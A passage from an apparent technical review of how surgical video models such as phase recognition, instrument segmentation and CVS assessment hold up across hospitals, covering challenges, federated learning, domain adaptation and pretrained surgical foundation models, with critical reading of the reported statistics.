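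The published error ranges greatly understate the uncertainty. The winning team in phase recognition, uniandes24, had an F1 of 69.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68.9% to 69.4%. The organisers calculated this interval by resampling the 323,025 test frames, but the team's F1 on the five test videos ranged from 42% to 81%. An interval based on the variation between videos would extend about 20 points either side of the average instead of 0.2. The runner-up, jmees inc., was 3.7 points behind overall but did better on two of the five videos.

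Some teams' choices could also make their models less reliable elsewhere. The jmees inc. model always predicted "preparation" during the first 80 seconds of video and never after 20 minutes. That rule may suit these operations, but it would be wrong for a patient whose adhesions take longer to clear. In the instrument task, two teams set aside random frames rather than whole videos for validation, which causes data leakage. They finished eighth and ninth of nine, though their networks also differed from the leaders'.

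### ROBUST-MIS: three steps away from the training data

An older competition controlled more carefully how much its test data differed from its training data. *Robust Medical Instrument Segmentation Challenge 2019* (Roß, Reinke and colleagues, 2020) used 30 bowel operations from Heidelberg University Hospital, all filmed with the same model of Karl Storz camera. The training data came from 16 operations that removed either the rectum or both the colon and rectum. The test had three stages, each less like the training data than the one before. For the last stage, the organisers did not tell teams which type of operation to expect.

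| Stage | Patients | Type of operation | Test operations | Dice, instruments together | Dice, instruments separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same as in training | Same as in training | 16 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 2 | New | Same as in training | 4 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| 3 | New | Removal of the sigmoid colon | 10 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The scores are medians of the teams' averages. The hospital and camera stayed the same, so the drop in scores from stage 1 to stage 2 measures the effect of new patients, and the drop from stage 2 to stage 3 mainly measures the effect of a new type of operation. In PhaKIR and the SAGES challenge, many conditions changed together.

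These drops are surprisingly small. The difference between familiar and new patients was 0.01 here, compared with 0.19 when Reinke and colleagues tested one network on bowel surgery. The competition teams may have trained more robust models. But stage 2 included only four operations, the two shortest of each type, and these may have been unusually easy.

The small loss at stage 3 does not mean that instrument models transfer well to every operation. Roß and colleagues point out that the three procedures are similar, and that removing the rectum includes parts of a sigmoid resection, so they expect larger losses with more varied surgery. Results from Kitaguchi and colleagues support this, as their network lost most of its accuracy when applied to gallbladder or liver surgery instead of bowel surgery.

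The ROBUST-MIS organisers also measured robustness without comparing groups of clips, by ranking teams on the 5th percentile of their Dice scores in stage 3, the value below which the worst 5% of frames fall. The team fisensee did significantly better than all nine others in the accuracy ranking for instruments together, but came fourth on robustness, with a 5th percentile of 0.34. The team haoyun had the highest, at 0.52. Four of the ten teams had a 5th percentile of zero, so they failed completely on at least one frame in twenty.

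This measure needs no information about devices or countries, and it can detect failures that nobody anticipated. But it does not identify their cause, and its ranking was less stable than the ranking by accuracy. Roß and colleagues therefore also examined what made frames difficult. When teams had to outline each instrument separately, the most accurate algorithm averaged a Dice score of 0.82 on frames with one instrument and 0.45 on frames with more than three. That difference is about nine times the fall between the first and last stages.

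The SAGES collection is large enough to support the stage that all three competitions lacked, a final test on hospitals absent from the training data. Its 54 institutions contributed about 19 clips each on average, so ten typical hospitals would supply fewer than 200. The organisers could have reserved all the clips from ten such hospitals for this stage and still had over 100 of the 300 test clips left for hospitals in the training data.

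## Training data from many hospitals

Models usually do worse at hospitals that contributed no training data, so developers try to collect videos from more hospitals, as the SAGES organisers did over three years. A larger collection contains more operations and a wider variety of equipment, patients and routines. It may also include examples from the hospital where the model will be tested, but this doesn't help hospitals outside the collection. To tell these effects apart, researchers have to change one factor at a time.

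| Effect to measure | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| More operations | Number of training videos | Mix of hospitals |
| More variety | Number of hospitals that supply the videos | Number of videos, with a test hospital that supplied none |
| Local examples | Whether the test hospital is one of the suppliers | Number of videos and of hospitals |

Most studies change at least two of these at once. For example, when Lavanchy and colleagues trained jointly on Bern and Strasbourg, they doubled the number of videos and included both test hospitals.

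### More operations

In *Impact of data on generalization of AI for surgical intelligence applications*, Bar, Neimark and colleagues (2020) collected 1,243 videos of gallbladder removal from six hospitals and more than 50 surgeons. For each second of video, one network estimates the probability of each of seven phases of the operation, using a surrounding clip of about 2.6 seconds. A second network processes the estimates for the whole operation, forwards and backwards, and corrects them, so the system needs a finished recording.

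Bar and colleagues trained their system on between 1 and 745 videos, using 187 others for validation and the same 311 for every test. The full system was 80% accurate with 50 training videos and 91.7% accurate with 745, an average gain of about 3 percentage points each time the number of videos doubled. They estimate that tens of thousands of videos would add only another 1 or 2 points, although a larger network might gain more.

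The researchers split the data by video, so the same hospitals and surgeons could appear in both training and testing. This curve therefore measures the effect of adding more operations from hospitals already in the training data. The researchers also found that accuracy was similar for most surgeons, but for the same reason, this does not show that the system would work for new ones.

To test performance on an unseen hospital, the researchers excluded the hospital that had supplied 1,002 of the 1,243 videos and retrained the system on the remaining 95 training videos. The retrained system was 89.6% accurate on test videos from the other hospitals but 79.2% accurate on those from the excluded one. The 10-point gap may partly reflect easier operations at the other hospitals, since a third of their videos come from Cholec80, in which the phases follow an unusually regular sequence.

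The fall from 91.7% to 79.2% also has two causes, because the researchers removed the test hospital's videos and most of the training data at the same time. If accuracy rises 3 points with each doubling of the training data, a system trained on 95 videos from the usual mix of hospitals would be about 83% accurate. On that rough estimate, about 9 points of the fall come from having fewer videos and about 4 from having none from the test hospital.

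Several authors worked for Theator, a company that sells surgical video software and has a commercial interest in showing that its models adapt to new hospitals. *Implementing an AI-powered endoscopic surgery video recording system* (2025) describes how four private hospitals in Israel later installed Theator's platform. Most of the videos are proprietary, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment. The dataset also leaves out some of the most difficult cases, such as conversions to open surgery.

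### Variety and local examples

In *Surgical Phase Recognition in Inguinal Hernia Repair*, Zang, Turkcan and colleagues (2023) compared variety with volume in training data across surgeons rather than hospitals. Of their 209 videos of robotic hernia repair, 186 came from one surgeon and 23 from seven others. A network trained on all 186 videos from the first surgeon was 48% accurate on the other seven surgeons' videos. A network trained on 173 of the first surgeon's videos and 15 from the others was 70% accurate on six of the others' remaining videos.

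The number of training videos hardly changed, so volume cannot explain the gain of 22 points. Zang and colleagues conclude that a variety of surgeons helps more than a large number of videos. However, the mixed network was trained on videos by the same surgeons it was tested on, so the gain may come from fitting those surgeons' habits. Leaving one surgeon at a time out of training, then testing on that surgeon's videos, would have shown whether variety also helps with surgeons who are not in the training data.

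Results from five hospitals suggest that local examples are especially valuable. Kassem, Alapatt and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Cycling (FedCy)*, combined Cholec80 with 25 gallbladder videos from each of four Italian hospitals and labelled them all by the same rules. They trained a phase recognition network that treats each frame separately. These are its F1 scores, in per cent:

| Training videos | Tested on Strasbourg | Average of the four Italian hospitals |
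|---|---|---|
| 40 from Strasbourg | 69.4 | 47.8 |
| Only the test hospital's own (40 or 13) | 69.4 | 61.9 |
| All 92 together | 72.5 | 68.5 |

At the Italian hospitals, training on 13 local videos gave scores 14 points higher than training on 40 videos from Strasbourg. The local training sets were smaller and each came from a single hospital, so neither the amount nor the variety of data can explain this advantage. Training on all the videos together added another 7 points, which could come from the larger amount of data or its greater variety. Each of the four Italian hospitals had only six test videos, but the pooled network beat the local one at all of them.

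None of these experiments isolates the effect of variety in the training data. The best hint comes from comparing studies. Accuracy at an unseen hospital fell by only 2 to 7 points in the study of complex gallbladder operations, which used training data from four hospitals. It fell by 13 to 26 points between Bern and Strasbourg, where gastric bypass models were trained on data from one hospital. More variety would explain the gap, but so would the fact that surgeons differ more in how they perform gastric bypass.

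### Fine-tuning on local operations

A hospital that did not contribute to the original training data can still *fine-tune* the finished model, which means continuing to train it on the hospital's own videos. Bar and colleagues did this with the system that had not been trained on videos from their largest hospital. Fine-tuning on 50 videos from that hospital raised accuracy there from 79% to 88%, and using 200 raised it to 90%. By the earlier estimate, 50 extra videos from any source would have added about 2 points, so most of the gain came from using local videos.

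Labelling fifty operations takes substantial work because someone has to label every second by the original rules. The hospital also needs further operations to choose the settings and test the result, and it needs access to the model's weights, which a vendor may not provide.

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse on other hospitals' videos, because training reduces errors on local videos without penalising new errors elsewhere. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. It could affect the hospital itself if the model gets worse on video from a camera that the hospital later buys, or on a type of case missing from its 50 videos. Bar and colleagues did not retest the fine-tuned system on the original hospitals' videos, so their study does not measure forgetting. Developers can check for forgetting by repeating the original tests after fine-tuning, and can reduce it by mixing some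 of the original videos into the new training data.

### Federated learning

Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from pooling their videos. *Federated learning* lets them train a shared model while the videos stay where they are. The standard version, federated averaging, works as follows:

1. A central server sends the same model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own videos for a set number of passes.
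3. Each hospital sends the changed weights back to the server.
4. The server averages them in proportion to the amount of data behind each copy. If hospital k holds a share pₖ of the data and returns weights wₖ, the new model is w = Σ pₖwₖ.
5. The server sends out the new model, and the cycle repeats.

In *swarm learning*, a variant, the hospitals exchange weights directly without a permanent central server.

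Averaging works well when hospitals have similar data, because their copies of the model change in similar ways. When the data differ, averaging can give a worse model than pooling would. Suppose a model has a single weight w, two hospitals have the same number of videos, and the error is 9w² at hospital A and (w − 1)² at hospital B. Training on pooled data would minimise the sum of the two errors, giving w = 0.1 and a total error of 0.9. If each hospital instead trains its own copy to the end, A's copy reaches w = 0 and B's reaches w = 1. Averaging them gives w = 0.5 and a total error of 2.5.

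Averaging after every training step would avoid this problem, since the average of the hospitals' steps would equal one step on the pooled data. But each exchange sends the whole model to every hospital and back. Even 20 rounds with three hospitals and a 338-megabyte model transfer about 40 gigabytes.

The federated network of Kassem and colleagues had an average F1 of 63.7% at the four Italian hospitals, compared with 68.5% for pooled training. It scored 74.0% in Strasbourg, slightly above pooled training. Strasbourg supplied 40 of the 92 training videos and so had the most influence on the federated average. At one Italian hospital, a network trained only on that hospital's 13 videos had an F1 of 69.7%, compared with 64.9% for the federated network.

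Hospitals can also take part without labelling anything. In the FedCy method, only Strasbourg supplies labels, while the Italian hospitals train their copies of the model to match corresponding moments in different unlabelled videos. This raised the Italian average from 47.8% to 56.9%, a gain about two thirds as large as the one each hospital got from labelling 13 videos and training on its own.

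### The FedSurg challenge

*Federated Learning for Surgical Vision in Appendicitis Classification* (Kirchner, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the first competition in federated learning for surgical video. Models had to grade inflammation of the appendix from 0 to 5, using 100 seconds of video from each operation. Three German hospitals supplied 40, 33 and 80 training videos, and a fourth supplied 29 for testing only. The organisers trained each team's model in a simulated network of hospitals.

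At the unseen hospital, the three teams' models had F1 scores of 23.0%, 7.8% and 4.8%. A model that always predicted grade 3, which 11 of the 29 patients had, would have scored about 9%. The organisers' network reached 26.3% when they trained it on pooled videos and 19.0% with swarm learning, so the task was hard even without federation. The dataset had 153 training labels, spread unevenly over six grades, whereas a phase recognition dataset has a label for every second of video.

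Kirchner and colleagues attribute the 7-point drop from pooled to swarm training to keeping the data apart. The evidence for a drop of that size is weak because it comes from 29 operations. Their P value of below 0.001 comes from a significance test on 10,000 resampled scores. Resampling the same 29 patients more often makes almost any difference look significant without adding information.

The competition also tested local fine-tuning. At the smaller hospitals, several fine-tuned models gave nearly every patient the same grade, probably because their few local videos contained mostly one or two grades. The organisers later tried low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small set of added weights. With a network that analyses several frames together, its average F1 was 21.5%, compared with 13.1% to 18.9% for the teams, and it did best at the hospital with 80 training videos. The local test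 sets had only 9, 10 and 22 videos. The organisers tested each fine-tuned model only at its own hospital, so they again did not measure forgetting.

A larger study of the same operation, *Privacy-Preserving Surgical Video Analysis with Swarm Learning* (2026), had more encouraging results. It used 397 videos from six hospitals in Germany and Portugal. Swarm learning consistently outperformed training at one hospital and, on external data, performed about as well as pooled training. The AUC was about 0.8 for the grade surgeons assign during the operation, but only about 0.6 (guessing would give 0.5) for the grade pathologists assign under the microscope.

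Differences between hospitals can also stop federated training from working. *Federated EndoViT* reports that standard methods failed to converge on collections of endoscopic images. Training succeeded with a method that favours weights whose error changes little when the weights shift slightly, so averaging them increases the error less.

### Labels and records

Hospitals that train a model together need the same labelling rules, which are harder to agree on when no hospital can see the others' videos. Rules written for one hospital may not suit another. Kassem and colleagues found that the Cholec80 rules rely heavily on which instrument is in view, and so assume that every team uses the instruments in the same way. They redefined the start of each phase by what the surgeon does. They also dropped the final phase, removal of the gallbladder from the body, because some hospitals take it out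 through the camera's port, where the camera cannot film it.

Each video also needs a record of its hospital, surgeon, camera system, surgical approach and case difficulty, with codes in place of names. Without the hospital's code, researchers cannot keep one hospital's videos out of training, and without a record of the camera, they cannot tell whether a new model of scope causes errors. *ATLAS* took all its videos from an existing collection with little information on patients, hospitals or equipment, so its developers could not measure how accuracy varies with any of them.

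Newer datasets are better documented. *FedSurg EndoVis 2024*, the competition's public data release, labels each video by hospital. TU Dresden's *Researchers Advance Privacy-Preserving AI for Patient-Level Analysis of Surgical Videos* (2026) announced the public release of data from 330 appendix operations at five German hospitals, including patients' age, sex, body mass index, medical history and laboratory results. Researchers could use these records to test accuracy in different patient groups.

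Routine recording makes a collection more representative, because nobody chooses which operations to keep. In the four Israeli hospitals, Theator's platform recorded 96.7% of 11,080 operations automatically.

Consent rules depend on the country and on whether the videos are anonymous. *Decentralized, privacy-preserving surgical video analysis with Swarm Learning* (Saldanha, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the six-hospital study, needed approval from four ethics boards, but local law did not require written consent for anonymised data. Federated learning did not remove the need for ethics approval, and it added technical problems. The hospitals named hardware failure and poor links to electronic patient records as the main barriers to using the system.

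### Removing frames filmed outside the body

A video is not anonymous if it shows a face, a name or a clock in the operating room. This can happen whenever the camera is outside the patient, for example while someone cleans the lens. Lavanchy and colleagues built OoBNet to find frames recorded outside the patient, and trained it on 24 videos of twelve types of operation in Strasbourg. Its F1 fell by up to 6.7 points in external tests, so distribution shift also affects tools that prepare training data.

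The fall in F1 had different consequences at different hospitals. Where it was largest, OoBNet still detected 99% of the outside frames, but 13% of the frames it flagged came from inside the body. Using it to delete frames would have removed about five and a half minutes of surgery from five operations. At another hospital, where F1 fell by 6.5 points, it missed 11% of the outside frames, which is a risk to privacy. Across all six external centres it missed about 5%, compared with 0.7% in the internal test. Outside frames were also much rarer in the external videos, but at the internal error rates this would have lowered F1 by only about 1 point.

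Some of the missed frames showed a bloodstained glove or the port-like inside of the metal flask in which staff clean the scope. The researchers reviewed all 557 missed frames from the internal and external tests. Three might have identified a member of staff, but none revealed a patient's identity or the date. The researchers still recommend that a person check every video before anyone stores or shares it. With a lower decision threshold, the model would miss fewer outside frames but delete more of the operation.

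Deleting frames can also bias the remaining data. OoBNet sometimes mistook smoke, or tissue very close to the lens, for a view outside the body. A hospital that deletes every flagged frame without checking may therefore remove some of the poor views that a surgical model most needs for training.

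## Training methods that reduce sensitivity to shift

Training a model on labelled videos from the hospital that will use it is very effective, but these videos are expensive and often unavailable. Researchers have therefore tried to make models depend less on local examples. Their methods differ in what they need from that hospital.

| Available from the new hospital | Name | What developers change |
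|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Domain generalisation | The original training, or a fixed treatment of every image |
| Unlabelled video | Domain adaptation | The model, before use |
| The operation being analysed | Test-time adaptation | The model, during use |

Augmentation, which raised scores in smoke and low light in the robot replays, is a popular form of domain generalisation.

### Matching colours

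The simplest approach leaves the model alone and alters the images. Imtiaz and Iakovidis convert each image to the Lab colour space, which has one scale for lightness, one from green to red and one from blue to yellow. For each scale, they calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ once over the whole training set and again for each new image. They then replace every pixel value v in the new image:

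new v = (σ of training set / σ of image) × (v − μ of image) + μ of training set

One study trained three networks to recognise polyps and tested them on three other datasets. The gains varied widely. AUC rose from 77% to 79% for one network on one dataset, and from 71% to 93% for another network on a dataset with only 30 polyp-free images. The paper's headline gain of 30.7% is the relative increase from 71% to 93%. The paper also reports that one network's specificity rose from 20% to 95%, but the sensitivity and F1 given for the same test imply a specificity of about 54%.

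The test datasets were unseen, and the method has no settings to tune on them. However, the formula assumes that an image's average colour comes mainly from the device, and in surgery the average also depends on what the camera is pointing at. Suppose the training set averages 25 on the green-to-red scale and a frame with heavy bleeding averages 40, with the same spread. The formula lowers a blood pixel from 50 to 35, which makes the blood look more like ordinary tissue. Calculating a single correction for each camera from many operations would avoid this, but it requires unlabelled video from the new hospital.

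### Exchanging frequencies

A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine. The amplitude A records how strong each pattern is, and the phase P records where its bright and dark bands fall. Phase carries most of the outlines, while the amplitudes of the broadest patterns carry overall colour and gradual changes in lighting. Fourier Domain Adaptation, which Imtiaz and Iakovidis used for comparison, gives an image x the broad amplitudes of another image y:

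x′ = F⁻¹[(M × A(y) + (1 − M) × A(x)) × e^(iP(x))]

F⁻¹ turns the result back into pixels, and M is 1 for the lowest frequencies and 0 for the rest. Developers have to choose the cutoff. Exchanging too few frequencies hardly changes the style, and exchanging too many leaves traces of y's content in the output. Developers can make training images look like the new hospital's, which requires some unlabelled images from there, or make the new hospital's images look like the training set. Imtiaz and Iakovidis adapted the new images and tried several settings. Even with the best one, the Fourier method usually did worse than their colour matching.

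### From simulator to real tissue

A surgical simulator can supply labelled video without involving patients, but its scenes are bright, bloodless and sharply outlined. *Surgical Visual Domain Adaptation* (Zia, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2021) reports on SurgVisDom, a competition that measured how well models transfer from simulator to real tissue. The models had to recognise dissection, knot-tying and needle-driving in 16 video clips of robotic surgery on pigs. In one category, teams could train on 450 simulator clips and 26 pig clips, and in the other, only on the simulator clips.

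He, Li and Xue (2026), in *CauCLIP*, later tackled the simulator-only category. Their model builds on CLIP, a general model that matches images with text, and compares each clip with written descriptions of the three tasks. During training, it also receives a copy of each clip with altered amplitudes:

new amplitude = (1 − β) × A(x) + β × A(x′)

Here x′ is another simulator image with a different background, and β is a random number between 0 and 0.5. The formula mixes all frequencies and needs no images of real tissue. One added training term rewards the model for matching the altered copy to the same description. A second term makes the features of a clip and its copy similar, and those of different clips dissimilar. This second term partly conflicts with the task, because many clips in a batch show the same activity.

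The table compares CauCLIP with an earlier CLIP-based model, SDA-CLIP, and with a competition team called SK. Balanced accuracy is the average recall over the tasks.

| Model | Training clips | Weighted F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | None | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| SK | Simulator | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| CauCLIP without its additions | Simulator | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| SDA-CLIP | Simulator | 0.63 | 0.47 |
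| CauCLIP | Simulator | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| SK | Simulator and pig | 0.80 | 0.78 |

A 2020 model trained with 26 pig clips did better than a 2026 model trained with none. The pig clips used for training and testing may share animals or operators, which would exaggerate that advantage. CauCLIP's score may also be too high, because He and colleagues chose the weights of the two added terms by comparing balanced accuracy and describe no validation set separate from the 16 test clips. They describe the task as phase recognition, but each test clip contains only one or two activities, so the benchmark does not test whether a model can handle phases in a different order.

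### Separating style from content

RobustSurg, by Ali and colleagues, makes a similar separation inside the network. It modifies a standard segmentation network, DeepLabv3+, as follows:

1. Make a colour-altered copy of each training image and pass both versions through the network.
2. In several layers, normalise each feature channel within each image by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes overall differences in colour and contrast, but also some useful information. For example, if a channel responds to redness, close-ups of dark red liver and of pale fat both end up with an average of zero.
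3. Restore the useful part. The difference R between the original and normalised features contains everything that step 2 removed. The network learns a weight α for each channel and adds αR back. An extra training term favours weights for which αR makes the predictions more certain and the remainder, (1 − α)R, makes them less certain.
4. Measure how strongly each pair of channels varies together in the original image and in its altered copy. If this relationship changes when only the colours have changed, it probably reflects style, so training pushes it towards zero.

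The researchers trained the network on CholecSeg8k, which comes from Strasbourg. For testing, they labelled 150 images from one HeiChole operation at Salem and 150 from one at Sinsheim. They also tested transfer between hospitals for eye surgery, and from white light to narrow-band light for polyps and Barrett's oesophagus. The table gives mean IoU, and its last column shows how much of the unmodified network's drop RobustSurg recovered.

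| Training and test data | Unmodified, familiar data | Unmodified, new data | RobustSurg, new data | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg to Salem | 0.877 | 0.445 | 0.486 | 9% |
| Strasbourg to Sinsheim | 0.877 | 0.410 | 0.504 | 20% |
| Cataract surgery, Brest to Klagenfurt | 0.736 | 0.299 | 0.453 | 35% |
| Polyps, white to narrow-band light | 0.814 | 0.643 | 0.783 | 82% |
| Barrett's, white to narrow-band light | 0.882 | 0.607 | 0.869 | 95% |

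RobustSurg recovered most of the loss when the light changed, but much less when the hospital changed. This would be expected if style accounts for only a small part of the difference between hospitals. The contrast is probably exaggerated because the researchers split CholecSeg8k by frame, which inflates the score of 0.877 on familiar data and therefore the apparent loss. The improvement of nearly 23% that the paper highlights is the relative gain at Sinsheim.

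About four fifths of the gain at Sinsheim came from the abdominal wall, the digestive tract and the liver. IoU for the gallbladder rose only from 0.26 to 0.28, and the test labels did not include the cystic duct. RobustSurg also outperformed seven other methods at both hospitals, beating the best of them by 0.02 at Salem and 0.05 at Sinsheim. These differences could easily change with another patient, because the test used only one operation from each hospital. An earlier method by Teevno and colleagues used the whitening of step 4 without the restoration of step 3, and added a rule that outlines should follow colour boundaries. It had an IoU of 0.780 on the same 42 narrow-band polyp images, so restoration does not seem essential there.

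The two German hospitals were unseen during training, and the researchers made most design choices using validation images from Strasbourg. But a clinician selected the test segments to match the surgical phases in the training data. This removed much of the difference in workflow, though a network that segments single frames does not model workflow.

### Classifying from objects

LG-DG, the baseline in the SAGES competition, limits the influence of appearance by describing the scene as a set of objects. *Optimizing Latent Graph Representations of Surgical Scenes for Zero-Shot Domain Transfer* (Satyanaik, Murali and colleagues, 2024) presents the method, which was designed to assess the CVS. A detector first outlines the instruments and five anatomical structures, including the cystic duct and artery. The model then builds a graph with one node for each object, containing its position, probable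 class and visual features. Links between the nodes represent the objects' relative positions. A graph neural network passes information along these links and predicts whether each of the three CVS criteria is met.

Whether two structures enter the gallbladder depends on how the objects are arranged, which a new camera does not change. To encourage the classifier to use this arrangement, training also makes it judge each image from the objects' positions and classes alone, from their appearance alone, and from the whole image's features alone. The judgment from positions and classes has a weight of 1, and the other two have a weight of 0.3 each.

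The researchers used 201 videos from Strasbourg and 70 from Sichuan. The table gives mAP in per cent. The scores for guessing are the average shares of test frames that meet the criteria.

| Model | Tested on Sichuan | Tested on Strasbourg |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 10.0 | 22.7 |
| Ordinary image network from the other hospital | 12.8 | 36.1 |
| Best earlier object-based model from the other hospital | 30.2 | 44.3 |
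| LG-DG from the other hospital | 33.3 | 48.0 |
| LG-DG, local classifier with the other hospital's detector | 44.2 | 57.9 |
| LG-DG, trained entirely on local data | 38.2 | 67.3 |

The ordinary network from Strasbourg was hardly better than guessing in Sichuan, whereas LG-DG kept much of its accuracy. Removing information about appearance may help more than LG-DG's new training terms. When the researchers deleted all visual features from LG-DG's predecessor, its mAP in Sichuan rose from 27.9 to 33.8, slightly above LG-DG's score.

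The classifier depends on the detector, so detection errors affect its output. For example, if the detector misses the cystic artery, the graph shows only one structure entering the gallbladder. On Strasbourg images, the Sichuan detector had an mAP of 17 for outlining objects, compared with 31 for the local detector. Using the Sichuan detector lowered the score of a classifier trained in Strasbourg from 67.3 to 57.9. Training the classifier in Sichuan as well lowered the score to 48.0, so detection errors explain about half of the total loss. The Strasbourg detector was about as accurate on Sichuan images as the Sichuan detector, probably because it had been trained on many more outlined images.

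Satyanaik and colleagues used the Sichuan data in the experiments that shaped LG-DG, so its score there is not from an unseen hospital. The Strasbourg result is a fairer test, and LG-DG's lead over the best earlier model was similar there, at nearly 4 points. Like RobustSurg, LG-DG processes single frames and does not address differences in workflow.

### Learning from unlabelled video

Hospitals can often provide recordings even if nobody has time to label them. Many domain adaptation methods train on a model's own predictions for these recordings, called *pseudo-labels*. This can help if the errors are scattered. For example, if a model mislabels three in ten clipping frames at random, a temporal network can learn from the correct majority. But if the model always mistakes a new brand of clip applier for a dissector, training on those pseudo-labels makes it more confident in its mistake,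 a problem called *confirmation bias*. Calculating the pseudo-labels once and never updating them increases this risk, according to *You Are Your Best Teacher* (2025), which uses self-training to track points in surgical video.

*Large-Small Model Collaboration for Zero-Shot Surgical Phase Recognition* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes LaST, a method intended to limit this bias. A large surgical model first labels each frame by comparing it with written descriptions of the phases. Two small temporal networks then learn from these labels. Networks tend to learn regular patterns before they memorise errors, so LaST treats the labels that a network fits easily as probably correct. Each network trains on the frames that the other has selected in this way, which makes it less likely to reinforce its own errors. The process runs for three rounds, and the networks' combined predictions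 in each round become the labels for the next.

LaST raised F1 from 35% to 58% on Cholec80 and from 23% to 61% on AutoLaparo, a dataset of hysterectomies. Using two networks instead of one added 4.5 points on Cholec80 but only 1.3 on AutoLaparo. Selecting frames by the model's confidence worked less well, because a model can be confident and wrong on unfamiliar data. LaST was still less accurate on Cholec80 than a network trained on human labels (71% versus 89%).

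LaST's temporal networks can learn the local order of phases, but only as far as the pseudo-labels reflect it. The researchers adapted the model to the test videos, without their labels, so the scores do not measure how it would perform on the hospital's next operation. They also chose the threshold for selecting frames by comparing results, apparently on the same videos, which would have required the human labels. Training also pushes the networks to predict every phase equally often, although real phases differ greatly in length. The same assumption would be dangerous in a CVS model, because at a hospital where surgeons achieve the CVS in 10% of operations, it would push the model to report success far too often.

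Domain adaptation has also improved skill assessment. *CoRe-DA* (Anastasiou, Caramalau and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict both a surgeon's score and the difference between two surgeons' scores. On unlabelled videos, the directly predicted score serves as the pseudo-label, and training adjusts only the predicted difference to match it. If training adjusted both predictions, they might converge on a meaningless answer, such as the same score for everyone.

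Adaptation raised the correlation with human scores from 0.20 to 0.46 when the model moved from open to robotic practice on a bench, and from 0.03 to 0.41 when it moved from robotic hysterectomy to prostate removal. The researchers again used the same target videos for adaptation and testing, and they tried out design choices on the bench videos. An ordinary network given labels for ten target videos reached 0.39 in the bench experiment, so adaptation helped about as much as labeling ten videos.

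### Adjusting to one operation

Test-time adaptation adjusts the model to each new video. *SurgSLOT* (2025) describes a method that fine-tunes an instrument segmenter on every video, starting from a single labelled frame. A hospital then has no fixed model to validate, and an early mistake can affect segmentation for the rest of the operation. *INCISE* (2026) avoids retraining by comparing each frame with labelled reference images that it never overwrites. It also uses its own labels for a limited number of recent frames, so a mistake can influence later frames only briefly.

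Yuan and colleagues' method, which uses a hospital's graph of phase order, also includes test-time adaptation. It predicts each frame's phase in three ways, by comparing the frame with a few labelled images, by comparing it with written descriptions, and by applying a small classifier trained on the labelled images. It then adjusts two added layers to make the predictions agree more closely, which takes 22 seconds for a 30-minute recording. All three predictions start from the same image features, so they can agree and still be wrong.

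With the larger set of labelled images, this adjustment raised F1 by about 3 points in both Strasbourg and Bern, much less than the local phase graph did. The graph comes from people who know how the hospital operates, so the model's mistakes cannot affect it.

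## Models pretrained on large collections of surgical video

In *self-supervised pretraining*, a network learns from unlabelled video by predicting hidden parts of its input. Unlike domain adaptation, which needs unlabelled video from the hospital that will use the model, pretraining can use video from anywhere, so developers can do it before they know which hospital or task the model will serve. They then fine-tune the network on a smaller labelled dataset for a task such as phase recognition.

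### Predicting the hidden parts of a clip

*Large-scale Self-supervised Video Foundation Model for Intelligent Surgery* presents SurgVISTA, which learns as follows:

1. Take 16 frames, four seconds apart, so that the clip covers about a minute.
2. Divide the clip into blocks that are two frames long and 16 × 16 pixels in area. This gives 196 positions at eight points in time, or 1,568 blocks.
3. Hide the same 85% of positions throughout the clip. If a hidden spot became visible a few seconds later, the network could copy it instead of learning how the scene fits together.
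4. Turn the roughly 235 visible blocks into features with an encoder, and predict the pixels of the hidden blocks from these features with a smaller network.
5. Adjust both networks to reduce the average squared difference between the predicted and true pixels.

The developers then discard the smaller network and fine-tune the encoder. SurgVISTA's encoder is also trained to match the features of EndoSSL, an earlier model trained on 23.3 million private surgical frames, so it benefits indirectly from far more video than its own collection. A related method, JEPA, predicts the features of the hidden parts instead of their pixels, so the network doesn't have to reproduce details such as the exact shape of a reflection.

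Pretraining on video from many cameras and operations could make these features more general. An encoder trained on images of graspers against yellow fat, red liver and pale bowel is more likely to have features that respond to a grasper in front of any of them. But pretraining does not make the features independent of the camera. To predict pixels, the network has to encode the picture's colour and sharpness, and this information can remain in the features. If developers then fine-tune on one hospital's labels, the model can still learn shortcuts specific to that hospital.

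### Four models and their gains

SurgRec, from *Scaling Video Pretraining for Surgical Foundation Models* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), was pretrained on the largest video collection of the four models compared here. The model in *LapaFM* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the smallest. ZEN comes from *A generalizable foundation model for intraoperative understanding across surgical procedures*. The table also includes three models for comparison: VideoMAE, which learned from everyday videos by the same hide-and-predict method; SurgeNet, an earlier surgical foundation model; and LoViT, a specialised phase recognition model.

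| Model | Pretraining videos | Approximate hours | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SurgRec | 10,535 | 2,400 | 3.2 points more accurate than VideoMAE over 16 datasets |
| SurgVISTA | 3,650 | 990 | 4.7 points more accurate than VideoMAE on hysterectomy phases |
| ZEN | Over 4,780 | 1,200 | Average score of 0.603 on 15 fine-tuned tasks, against 0.550 for SurgeNet |
| LapaFM | About 250 | 230 | 93.1% accuracy on Cholec80, about 2 points above LoViT |

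Hours of video are a better measure of a collection's size than frame counts. SurgRec has 214.5 million frames, 60 times SurgVISTA's 3.55 million, but SurgRec appears to count every frame, while SurgVISTA keeps one per second. If SurgRec's video runs at 25 frames per second, it has about 2.4 times as much footage as SurgVISTA. LapaFM's abstract reports more than 20,000 minutes of video, but the amounts in its data section add up to 13,674 minutes.

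SurgRec's gain is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Lu and colleagues state a gain of 3.18 points, but their results for the 16 datasets give an average gain of 17.0 points, and their average over four types of surgery gives 5.4. Different weighting cannot explain all of this, because VideoMAE's reported average for robotic surgery (42.2%) is higher than its score on either robotic dataset (15.7% and 26.0%).

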